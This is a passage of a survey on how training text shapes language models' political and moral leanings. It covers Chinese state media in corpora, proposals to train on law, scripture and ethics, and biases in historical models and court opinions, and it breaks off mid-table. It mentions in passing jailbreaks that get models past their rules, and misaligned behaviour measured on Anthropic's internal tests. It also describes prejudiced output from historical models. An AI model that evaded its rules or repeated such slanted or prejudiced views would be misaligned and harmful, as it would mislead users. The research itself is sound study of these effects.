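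The way the issues are worded also raises the correlation. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four. The stances in RefinedWeb, Falcon's corpus, follow from the published document counts:

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance | Left-wing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | Support |
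| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | Support |
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | Support |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | Support |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | Oppose |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | Oppose |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | Oppose |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | Oppose |

RefinedWeb leans left on all eight issues, so its stances are positive on the first four and negative on the rest. Any model that leans left on every issue will have the same pattern of signs. Suppose a model leaned left on every issue, but with RefinedWeb's eight strengths of leaning shuffled at random among the issues. Its correlation with RefinedWeb would still be about 0.8 on average. Falcon's correlation is 0.88. Most of that figure could therefore come from a general leftward lean in both the text and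 the model, even if the model doesn't match the text in how strongly it leans on each issue.

The correlation also doesn't show that a model follows its own corpus rather than English web text in general. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon's correlation with the Pile must lie between 0.84 and 0.91, even though the Pile is Pythia's corpus. Researchers would need corpora with different stances to separate the two explanations. Ceron and colleagues call their results associative rather than causal.

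### Chinese state media in the corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Chinese state media, including a controlled change to the training text. The researchers first measured how much state media text an ordinary corpus contains. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts written by the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

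About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher on political subjects, reaching 24% for one of the search terms for leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the wording, so an audit by website would miss most of the matches.

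Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the researchers tested whether the developers' models had memorised the material. They gave each model the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase and checked whether it could finish the phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases from state media, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This suggests that similar text was in their training data, but doesn't show how much.

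To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that matched state media

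They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 trained on the instructions but not the added text. If the added text had no effect, each version would give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The researchers give the example of asking whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, as the original had. The model trained on unscripted state media answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted articles called China a democratic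 country.

The versions differed only in the added text, so the text caused the change. The comparison with matched articles separates the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese news about the same events. The effect was also partly specific to the language. It carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, but the English answers changed too.

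The size of the effect in an ordinary model is less certain. In CulturaX, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state media, while in the experiment's first version all the added documents were scripted. The researchers also added them at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. The 80% is a share of comparisons won, so it doesn't measure how large each change was. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 but don't know how closely either experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

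### The same pattern in commercial models

If state media influence commercial models in this way, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on questions about other subjects. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

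The researchers also tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, later repeated the tests with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. The 95% interval is about −0.94 to −0.80, much narrower than for eight policy issues.

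This correlation can't by itself identify the cause, because countries with little press freedom may also differ from others in wealth, in how much text they publish online and in what their citizens prefer to write. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the local country, so the models are unlikely to have a general tendency towards cheerful answers in those languages. Together with the Llama experiment, these results are good evidence that state media affect commercial models, though they can't show how large the effect is.

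Governments also change a corpus by removing text. If a country's websites contain 60 pages that support the government and 40 that criticise it, and censors delete 30 of the critical pages, the critical share falls from 40% to 14% without anyone writing propaganda. Waight and colleagues discuss censorship as part of media control, but their training experiment only added documents. An experiment on censorship would have to compare models trained with and without the deleted pages, which are hard to find after deletion.

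Censorship can also affect the model directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that a model inherits from its training text from restrictions that regulators require companies to impose. Outsiders have difficulty separating the two. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of their questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did. The Chinese text in its corpus, its post-training and government rules could all have contributed.

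### Other attempts to change the text

A few other studies have altered political content during training. Ceron and colleagues cite experiments in which further training moved models slightly away from the left, and one in which changing a model's politics in one language also changed its answers in others. *From Data to Model in Bias* also reports a fine-tuning experiment and concludes that political bias in web text can pass into a model's output. These experiments show that further training on selected text can change a model's politics, but not how much of the model's existing bias came from its original corpus.

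*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding bias against ethnic, religious and other protected groups in the pretraining text itself. The method detects mentions of these groups, then classifies the regard expressed, meaning whether the text presents the group well or badly. Regard should be a better measure than the sentiment words that Dodge and colleagues counted, because a sentence about a group's suffering can be sad without presenting the group badly.

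A developer could use such labels to remove some of the negative text about each group. This could also remove accurate reports of discrimination if the classifier mislabels descriptions of prejudice as endorsements of it. Testing whether the change reduces a model's bias would require training two otherwise identical models, one on the original text and one on the rebalanced text, then comparing their bias and checking what the second model had lost.

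### Larger models and instruction tuning

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested how biases vary among finished models. They wrote about a thousand sentences for each of twelve tasks, such as judging a country's credibility or a company's financial risk, and filled each sentence with different names. Every sentence contained enough information to determine the right answer, so any change in the model's prediction must come from the name. For example, if a country promises funding that turns out not to exist, the answer should be "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

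They repeated this with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, in three languages, with four kinds of prompt and sixteen models, producing 1.9 billion data points. A name's score is how much better or worse than average the model's predictions for it are, in standard deviations, given the same sentences. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Western countries averaged +0.28 and countries of the Global South −0.05. The gap between politicians was much smaller, with those from the left and centre averaging +0.04 and those from the right −0.05.

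Larger models were more biased, with an average deviation from zero of 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will rely less on reputation and more on the evidence it is given. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained after pretraining to follow requests, had smaller biases than base models (0.346 compared with 0.432), but in the same direction. The size of this reduction, about 20%, is doubtful because the paper gives the same two numbers for a different measure, the variation between languages.

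Elbouanani and colleagues did not examine any training text, so their audit can't establish where these biases come from. They also found that Russia and China scored lower in their own languages than in English, which conflicts with Waight and colleagues' results. The difference may come from the task. The models in the audit labelled short sentences translated from English, while those in the state media study wrote their own answers about leaders and institutions, which gives more opportunity to repeat the phrases of state media. Using only one of these tasks could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about a model's bias in a language.

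### What post-training changes and what it leaves

Post-training can change how strongly a model expresses a view without changing the view itself. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model and every later version leaned in the same political direction, but the later versions gave stronger and more consistent answers. On average, 2.5% of documents in the post-training data were political, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining corpora, but the political text in post-training leaned further left.

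It is hard to tell how much of that strengthening was political. Base models often answer a questionnaire inconsistently, and their answers average out to a weak stance. Training a model to answer properly would make an existing lean easier to see, even if the new text had no political content. Only the Olmo family had data for every stage, so the pattern may differ in other models.

The Llama experiment provides stronger evidence that a bias from pretraining can survive post-training. The versions still gave different answers about China after the same instruction tuning, which contained no scripted news. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the instructions translated into Chinese, in case the effect depended on tuning in another language. But both rounds of tuning were fairly light, and neither aimed to remove political bias.

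Developers can also use post-training to change a model's politics deliberately, and a company's rules may then matter more than its corpus. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects which text it chooses, which languages the model supports and how its answers are moderated, so an outsider who sees only the finished model can't easily separate these influences. Access to the base model helps, because a bias already present there can't have come from post-training.

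A model's answers can change while the underlying bias remains. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the difference between Chinese and English answers by translating prompts behind the scenes or by fine-tuning the model extensively. The test that exposed state media's influence would then stop working, even if the scripted articles were still in the corpus.

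## The case for and against training on normative texts

In the Llama experiment, a few thousand articles scripted by the Chinese government were enough to change what a model wrote about China. A developer might hope to use the same effect for good by choosing laws, scriptures or works of ethics instead. Researchers have variously proposed training the model directly on such texts, using them to judge its output, and rewriting the whole corpus to teach good values.

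### Law as a record of settled values

In the most detailed proposal, *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that developers should take an AI system's values from democratically made law instead of from moral philosophy or their own beliefs. Statutes record what a society has decided. A ban on phoning while driving, for example, shows that legislators think the convenience isn't worth the risk of a crash. Court opinions show how judges apply a general rule to a particular case, which is useful because nobody can write down in advance what a model should do in every situation.

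Nay also wants models to learn the duties of company directors and investment advisers, who must put other people's interests before their own. Courts and regulators have documented many cases of people keeping or breaking these duties. A model could learn the general standard from these records in pretraining, and later training on human feedback could adapt that standard to the person the model works for. Public law would limit what the model may do to everyone else.

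Nay gives six reasons for preferring law to moral philosophy. No ethical theory is precise enough to build from, and nobody has tested one in practice the way courts test laws. Philosophers have no settled precedents. They also have no procedure for getting a whole society to accept a theory, or for revising it when people's views change, while legislatures have both. Finally, companies fear fines and their managers fear prison, so they have a motive to deploy a law-abiding model even if one that was only ethical would lose to competitors.

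He also considers legislation better evidence of public values than polls. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent national issues, and the answers depend on the wording, while legislators who misjudge opinion can lose their seats. This argument is weakest for obscure laws, because few voters notice them and legislators risk little by following a lobbyist instead. Nay accepts that special interests influence legislation and suggests weighting each law by how well it expresses citizens' views, but leaves the method for future research.

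Law also gives more guidance on what to avoid than on what to do, as Nay acknowledges. Training a model on every statute would teach it not to defraud a grieving customer, but little about how to comfort one.

### A comic strip as a source of norms

Stories cover more of everyday life, and some of them come with moral labels. In the American children's comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. In 2019 Spencer Frazier and colleagues used the strip to train a classifier that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

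Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, then used this classifier to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Training on good examples alone would have required a very large normative corpus, and none existed, so they had GPT-2 write sentences to continue a story and used the classifier to classify each one. They increased the training penalty on sentences it labeled non-normative. People then rated sentences the model had written before and after this training.

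| Source of the story openings | Unacceptable before | Unacceptable after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday stories | 58.5% | 22.6% | 61% |
| Science fiction plots | 26.6% | 18.3% | 31% |
| Plot ideas from a writers' handbook | 72.9% | 53.1% | 27% |

The comic strip contributed little to the largest reduction. The classifier trained on it worked poorly on everyday stories, so the researchers collected new labels and trained another. For the other two sources, they trained the original classifier further on sentences from each. The handbook result is also uncertain because it comes from only about 50 sentences from each version of the model, and the drop of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points.

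The experiment shows that developers can use a small normative text to judge a much larger body of writing. But the standards in that text may be narrow. Peng and colleagues note that Gallant is an exemplary child by the standards of Western society at the time of the comics.

### Building values into the whole corpus

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose the most radical version. They object that developers build a model's abilities first and add values afterwards, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They would rewrite the corpus so that it teaches values from the first token, in four ways:

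- **A single narrator.** Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would get a first-person account of someone reading it.
- **Experience and reflection.** The narrator would comment on the material, for example by noticing how a scientist who falsified data needed more and more lies.
- **Conversation.** The narrator would talk with teachers, friends and relatives, such as a grandfather who explains why kindness matters.
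- **Order.** Simple definitions of honesty would come first, then historical cases of corruption, and finally hard dilemmas in medicine, journalism and law.

Nobody could rewrite trillions of tokens by hand, so Aydin and colleagues propose using an existing language model. They report no experiments, but they expect the new model to learn the older one's values along with its knowledge, and to hold them more firmly. Developers then wouldn't have to write the values down as rules. But the older model got its values from its own developer's post-training, so the method doesn't settle whose values to teach.

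### The argument for normative texts

These proposals have different details, but most of the reasons for them fit into one argument:

1. A model's picture of good conduct depends partly on how its corpus describes and judges conduct.
2. Web text mostly records what people say, while normative texts record what they endorse on reflection.
3. Some normative texts, above all laws, have passed through a public procedure for settling disagreements.
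4. Values that a model learns in pretraining last better than values that developers add later.
5. Developers should therefore give normative texts more weight in pretraining than a web crawl would give them.

The experiments on political content support the first premise, at least for opinions. The second is true only in general. Someone who insults a stranger online may still believe in courtesy, but a crawl will contain the insult. Peng and colleagues point out that web text also includes trolling, in which people break norms on purpose. On the other hand, a statute can be a hurried compromise that no legislator much likes, and the web has a lot of thoughtful advice.

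The third premise applies to democratic law much better than to scripture or philosophy, which is why Nay wants law to come first and ethics second. The premise also doesn't cover countries where citizens can't vote out their lawmakers.

Aydin and colleagues support the fourth premise by pointing to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. They argue that a model's values can't be very deep if users can get around them with a clever prompt. The Llama experiment gives the premise some support, because the effect of the scripted articles survived instruction tuning. But those articles came at the end of pretraining, so the result supports using normative texts before post-training, but not from the first token. Midtraining might work as well or better, and would be far cheaper than rewriting a corpus.

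### Predicting a text is not obeying it

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and a model can predict a commandment without following it. If it assigns a high probability to "steal" after "Thou shalt not", it has learned the commandment's wording. A model that knows fraud law well could help a user commit fraud and avoid prosecution, and Nay himself warns that AI systems could find and exploit loopholes. A reader commenting on Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* similarly argues that religious texts might only make a chatbot better at simulating a religious person.

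Aydin and colleagues agree that this is a problem with ordinary pretraining. They describe a base model as a "mixture of personas" that can continue the writing of anyone in its corpus. Adding texts by virtuous people would not remove the dishonest personas. They propose the single narrator, hoping that the model will adopt this character by default. That might work, but the model could also learn to write reading diaries without adopting the narrator's character elsewhere.

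A more modest reply is that knowing norms is useful to a model even if it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. A model has to recognise a conflict of interest before anyone can train it to avoid one. On this view, normative texts supply concepts in pretraining, and post-training teaches the model to act on them. This position seems more plausible, but accepting it means giving up much of the hope that pretraining alone could make a model good.

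### How much normative text there is

An English Bible has roughly 800,000 words, or about a million tokens. In a training run of six trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, one copy is one six-millionth of the text. Even 20 copies, about the most that is useful for a scarce source, would make up only one token in 300,000.

Normative texts would make up a much larger share of midtraining data than of pretraining data. A thousand works of a million tokens each, repeated 20 times, would come to 20 billion tokens, or a fifth of Olmo 3's midtraining data. Developers can also use short texts to judge other writing, as Peng and colleagues did, or have a language model write synthetic documents based on them.

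Law is much less scarce. The government and legal part of Common Corpus has about 200 billion tokens excluding American patents, although these include company filings, which aren't normative. A developer who collected every available normative text and used each in proportion to its length would therefore get mostly law, from countries that publish their laws and court opinions online. To give scripture and philosophy a larger share, the developer would need to set separate mixture weights for them.

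### Institutions and elites wrote most of the texts

Legislators, judges, clergy and professors wrote most normative texts, and for much of history nearly all of them were men. Their texts may contain values that most people have since abandoned. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held political power when it was made, and that some laws change too slowly to express current views. He replies that the alternatives are worse. Citizens can at least vote out their legislators, but not a company's ethics team or its data labelers.

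That reply doesn't work for religion, where the choice of written sources favours some traditions. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, a view he associates with religions based on scripture, chiefly the Abrahamic ones (Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*). If developers extract rules from texts, they may distort traditions in which ritual and relationships matter more. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of religious studies, adds that Buddhists and Hindus did not see their traditions as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived. A developer who gives each "world religion" an equal share of tokens is therefore relying on a fairly recent Western classification.

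Developers could add recorded sermons, oral histories and accounts of how people practise their religion. This would broaden the sources but weaken the original case for them, because such accounts describe what people do as well as what they endorse.

### What moral judgement needs from ugly text

Even if good text improves a model, removing bad text could leave it less able to recognise cruelty and deceit, as the earlier work on removing toxic text suggests. *Goofus and Gallant* itself teaches by contrasting bad behaviour with good. Whether a passage is harmful also depends on its context. Peng and colleagues observe that heroes often use violence for good ends, and that people quote abusive language to criticise it.

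A developer can add normative texts without removing anything, so this objection applies only to proposals that do both. Aydin and colleagues would keep accounts of wrongdoing but have the narrator draw a lesson from them, as with the scientist who falsified data. That preserves the facts, but it also trains the model on a judgment about them. Fraud is an easy case because nearly everyone condemns it. For a strike, a revolution or a divorce, the developer would have to decide what the lesson was.

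### Who chooses, and whether moral views can be averaged

Someone has to select the texts, and at present a company usually does. The issue became public in September 2025, when the broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Carlson contrasted the Gospel of John with the Marquis de Sade as sources of morality and asked whom OpenAI had consulted. Altman replied that it had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, according to theaiphilosopher's *The Disturbing Sam Altman Interview That Should Alarm Us All*.

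*AI needs to be trained on a theology of human dignity*, a Religion News Service column, describes Altman as losing sleep over which texts should teach ChatGPT morals. But according to Fortune's (2025) report of the interview, he placed most of the moral choice later in the process. He said the base model reflects "the collective of humanity, good and bad", and that OpenAI adds a model spec, a written code of behaviour, on top. He and the board make the final decisions about that code, and he said he is the person to hold accountable.

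Nay objects to companies setting ethics "by fiat" and sees law as a standard from outside the company. But the company would still decide which countries' laws to use and how much weight to give them. The best reply to the worry about power is that developers can't avoid such choices. Every filter and mixture weight already favours some values, usually without anyone discussing it. Aydin and colleagues also deny that a base model trained on raw web text is neutral. If that is right, publishing the list of normative texts and their weights would at least let outsiders criticise the choice.

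Altman said he didn't want to impose his own views and that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. He also spoke of the collective moral view of OpenAI's users, who he thinks will come to resemble the whole world. For now the two populations differ, because people who write in English are heavily overrepresented among chatbot users.

The Religion News Service columnist calls the aim incoherent because the world's moral views contradict one another and don't form a consensus. In an invented example that supports this, three traditions answer three questions, and a developer takes the majority view on each.

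| | Is it wrong to kill any creature that can suffer? | Can fish suffer? | Is it wrong to kill fish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tradition B | Yes | No | No |
| Tradition C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view contradicts itself even though each tradition is consistent. The columnist concludes that AI companies should listen to explicitly religious voices, especially on human dignity, but this does not follow from the majority view's inconsistency. If no neutral blend of the traditions exists, a theology of human dignity is not neutral either, because some people reject it.

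A model pretrained on the texts of all three traditions can learn to continue each in its own terms, so the developer doesn't have to average them during pretraining. The contradiction appears when post-training teaches the model to give one answer in a single voice. A developer could instead have it explain what each tradition holds and give its own answer only where they agree. A comment on the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* recommends something similar, starting from the few moral principles that researchers have found in widely different cultures. Such principles are very general, though, and people who agree that promises matter can still disagree about whether a particular promise is binding.

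### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in consulting religious thinkers. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, about 15 of them met with the company in late March 2026 to discuss how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. An April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. In May, at the Vatican's presentation of an encyclical on AI, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah (2026) spoke of questions that religious traditions "have carried for millennia".

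In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic says these meetings may inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it tests. They were not about training Claude on more scripture. Anthropic is mainly interested in how good character forms and does not want to align Claude with any single tradition. This avoids some of the problems with treating religion as a rule book. But Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar and member of Meta's Oversight Board, told Fauria that AI tends to mix traditions together until it "makes sense of none of it".

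Participants and outsiders disagreed about the value of the meetings. Beliefnet (2026) reports that some of the Christians initially wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would have noticed if it wasn't. He also said people at his meeting were unsure what to do with the information afterwards. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may make more sense to judge companies by their actions and business incentives than by their sincerity. She also worries that religious language encourages tribal thinking and gives leaders more power over their followers.

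Anthropic has described one concrete result so far. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about mentors who act as an external conscience, so the company gave Claude a tool that returns a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and building the tool into Claude's decisions markedly reduced misaligned behaviour on several internal tests. Anthropic has not yet separated the effect of the reminder from that of pausing to reflect.

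## Historical biases in laws, scriptures and old books

Many laws, scriptures and works of ethics come from societies that accepted slavery or denied women the vote, and licence rules lead developers to use more old books. A developer who wants such texts for their moral content needs to know how much a model will also learn their biases.

### Scoring actions by sentence similarity

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, made an early attempt to measure the values in texts of different ages. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two lists measures their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. To score an action, the researchers put it into a question and compared the question with two opposite answers:

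score = cos(answer yes, question) − cos(answer no, question)

For example, suppose the question "Should I harm people?" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with "Yes, I should" and 0.67 with "No, I should not" (both numbers are invented). Its score is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the question is closer to the "no" answer. The researchers repeated this with ten forms of question, such as "Is it okay to…?", and averaged the scores. The average for harming people was −0.058, one of the lowest among the actions they tested.

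They then retrained the encoder on one group of texts at a time and scored the actions again. The groups were Reuters news from three periods between 1987 and 2009, British Library books from 1510 to 1899, and a set that combined the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and a Buddhist text with 193 national constitutions. The encoder was trained to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence, so it learned which words and phrases go together in each source.

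Killing people and stealing money scored very low in every set of texts, but the rankings of other actions varied. Marrying and becoming a good parent were near the top in the news of 1987 and 1996–97. By 2008–09 both had fallen, while going to work and going to school had risen. Going to church ranked 11th in the religious and constitutional set. Trusting strangers also scored well in that set, but not in the books or the news, where trusting friends did.

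The method is too simple to show what a text approves of. Adding kind adjectives raises the score, so "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scores +0.0191. Before retraining, the encoder scored torturing prisoners as good and gave eating animal products a lower score than killing people. It also handles negation badly, which is a problem for texts full of prohibitions, since "steal" appears both in a commandment against theft and in a thief's boast.

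The comparison between sources also has problems. Some actions' scores changed after retraining on texts that never mention them. The encoder had already learned from modern web text, so each score mixes old and new associations. One set combines scriptures and national constitutions, so it's unclear which of them favours trusting strangers. The experiment shows that the choice of text changes a model's moral associations, but a change in score is poor evidence of what people in a given century believed.

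### Models trained only on old text

A historical language model provides a more direct test. Its developers train it from scratch on text from before a chosen year, so it has few modern associations, and it writes whole passages that people can read and judge. Three projects cover different periods and places. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest, an English model called talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, also in English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small Polish models trained for about $104 in computing costs.

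| | talkie | TypewriterLM | Largest Polish model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 349 million |
| Tokens in the corpus | 260 billion | 54 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Dates of the text | Before 1931 | 1700–1913 | 1800–1918 |
| Main contents | Books, newspapers, journals, patents, court cases | Books from Harvard Library (97.68%) | Newspapers and magazines, mostly from one library in Kraków |

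These models lack most later knowledge. When Kocur prompted the largest Polish model about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the date as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

They also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. Kocur prompted two of the Polish models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period when Galicia was an Austrian province. The model with 107 million parameters continued with a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model produced a passage in the style of a population survey, with invented statistics. It put the number of foreign Jews in the province at 700,000 and, a few lines later, the total number of Jews at 82,000. Kocur points out that the prompt names the topic, so these passages show that the models can produce such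 writing but not how often they do.

To estimate how often it happens unprompted, Kocur took 2,577 openings from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group and had the largest model continue them. A word list found such a group in 320 of the continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. The estimated share of all continuations is therefore:

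12.4% × (3 ÷ 32) ≈ 1.2%

With only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3%. It also depends on the judge. Five recent language models applied the same written criterion to 301 of the continuations, and the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%.

The unprompted rate probably understates the problem for an assistant, because users ask about Jews, women and foreigners by name. However, nearly all the training text for these three models is old, so a developer who adds some old books to a modern web crawl should expect a weaker effect. These experiments don't measure how much weaker it would be.

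### Whose past it is

A model trained on old print learns from the people whose words reached print and whose books a library later kept and scanned. TypewriterLM's corpus includes records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, with the words of defendants and witnesses who may have left no other text. These records make up 0.07% of the tokens. Parliamentary debates have about five times as many tokens, and Harvard's books about 1,400 times as many. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus represents the United States and Britain but not the rest of the English-speaking world.

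The Polish corpus is just as concentrated. Kocur traced 78.6% of the text to the digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Of the scanned documents, 94% are issues of periodicals, and 62% came out in Austria-Hungary, mostly in Kraków and Lwów. The models' output about Jews therefore largely reflects the periodical press of two cities. Polish villagers of the time may have thought differently, but they wrote very little of this text.

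Talkie's answers about itself give some idea of the typical author in its corpus. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested the model before its release asked it 70 times for its profession, age and home. It nearly always answered as a man, often from London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or gentleman. The historian also asked it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the end of its corpus, and in one reply Buchanan was president and Lincoln was expected to succeed him.

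Part of this Victorian character may come from post-training. Talkie's developers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, including one from 1859, to train it to converse. According to the historian, these normative texts moved the model's conversational voice towards "the late Victorian parlor" even though the base model contained information about the 1920s. If that is right, a small set of old conduct books visibly changed the model late in training, and developers should consider this before using old works of ethics at that stage.

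People can easily mistake such a model's answers for the views of people in its period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either talkie or a modern model. The participants also guessed how their model would judge situations taken from old opinion polls, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her. Those assigned to talkie rated how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty at 5.49 out of 7 before the conversation and 4.66 afterwards. In the group with the modern model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

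Participants evidently found talkie's judgements less admirable than they had expected judgements from the past to be. But Yakura and colleagues warn that its answers don't establish what people of the period believed, because the model extrapolates from a partial and unevenly preserved written record. The two models also differ in style and ability, which could account for some of the change.

### Why court opinions carry old discrimination

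Old biases are a particular problem in legal text because judges cite old cases when deciding new ones. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled *Pile of Law*, a dataset of 256 gigabytes of legal and government text from 35 sources, most of it American. They warn that some of the court opinions rely on precedents from legal regimes that discriminated by race or on other grounds. A judge who cites such a case on a point of contract law or procedure keeps it in use, even if nobody would now defend the rest of it.

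Bias also enters in less obvious ways. Judges have to apply the law, even when it is unjust. Some lawyers consider it their duty to use a stereotype if it helps a client. Professional rules now forbid open slurs, so recent opinions contain them mainly in quoted evidence. But the rules allow language that reflects unconscious bias.

Henderson and colleagues were aware of these problems but kept the offensive content. They argue that the public has a strong interest in these decisions, which record what government institutions did and may still bind people. A legal model has to handle the major civil rights cases, and it can't do so without learning about the unjust laws those cases struck down. They also wanted others to use the collection to develop better filters.

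The filters they tested would have made a poor selection. They ran four toxicity classifiers on sentences from the US Supreme Court, with these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Passage | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857), ruling that a Black descendant of slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving* (1967), quoting a ban on interracial marriage before striking it down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

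All four classifiers gave *Loving* the higher toxicity score. With a cutoff of 0.55, Detoxify and Toxigen would both discard the passage from *Loving*, a civil rights ruling, and keep the one from *Dred Scott*, which Henderson and colleagues call the most notoriously racist decision in American history. The archaic wording of *Dred Scott* may have lowered its scores. The share of sentences the classifiers flagged in civil rights cases rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling segregation and probably quoting many racist laws to reject them.

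### What a model learns from an overruled case

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers, on the theory that separate facilities could be equal. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court rejected that theory for public schools, and later decisions extended the ruling to other public facilities.

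If a developer removes *Plessy* because it is racist, the training data no longer includes the language that the Court rejected in *Brown* for contradicting its finding that segregation is harmful. The model might still learn from *Brown* that segregation is unconstitutional, but be unable to explain how judges had defended it for 58 years.

If *Brown* is missing instead, the corpus presents "separate but equal" as current law. This happens in a corpus that ends in 1913, like TypewriterLM's. It can also happen in a modern corpus if a toxicity filter removes the civil rights cases, or if the old opinions are free to use and the later commentary is under copyright. A developer who collects only court opinions could also miss reversals made outside the courts, such as the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, which overturned *Dred Scott* on citizenship.

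Including both cases in the data may not be enough either. Lower courts applied *Plessy* for decades, and the many routine decisions that follow an old rule can outweigh the few that abolish it.

### Four remedies

A developer can exclude outdated texts, reduce their weight, attach dates to them, or pair them with later texts that criticize or repeal them. In an invented example, a corpus contains 300 opinions that apply a segregation rule and 100 later ones that reject it, and an ideal model reproduces these proportions. The table shows how often the model would treat the rule as valid under each of the first three options.

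| Remedy | Opinions for and against, after weighting | Question without a date | Question dated after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 and 100 | 75% | 75% |
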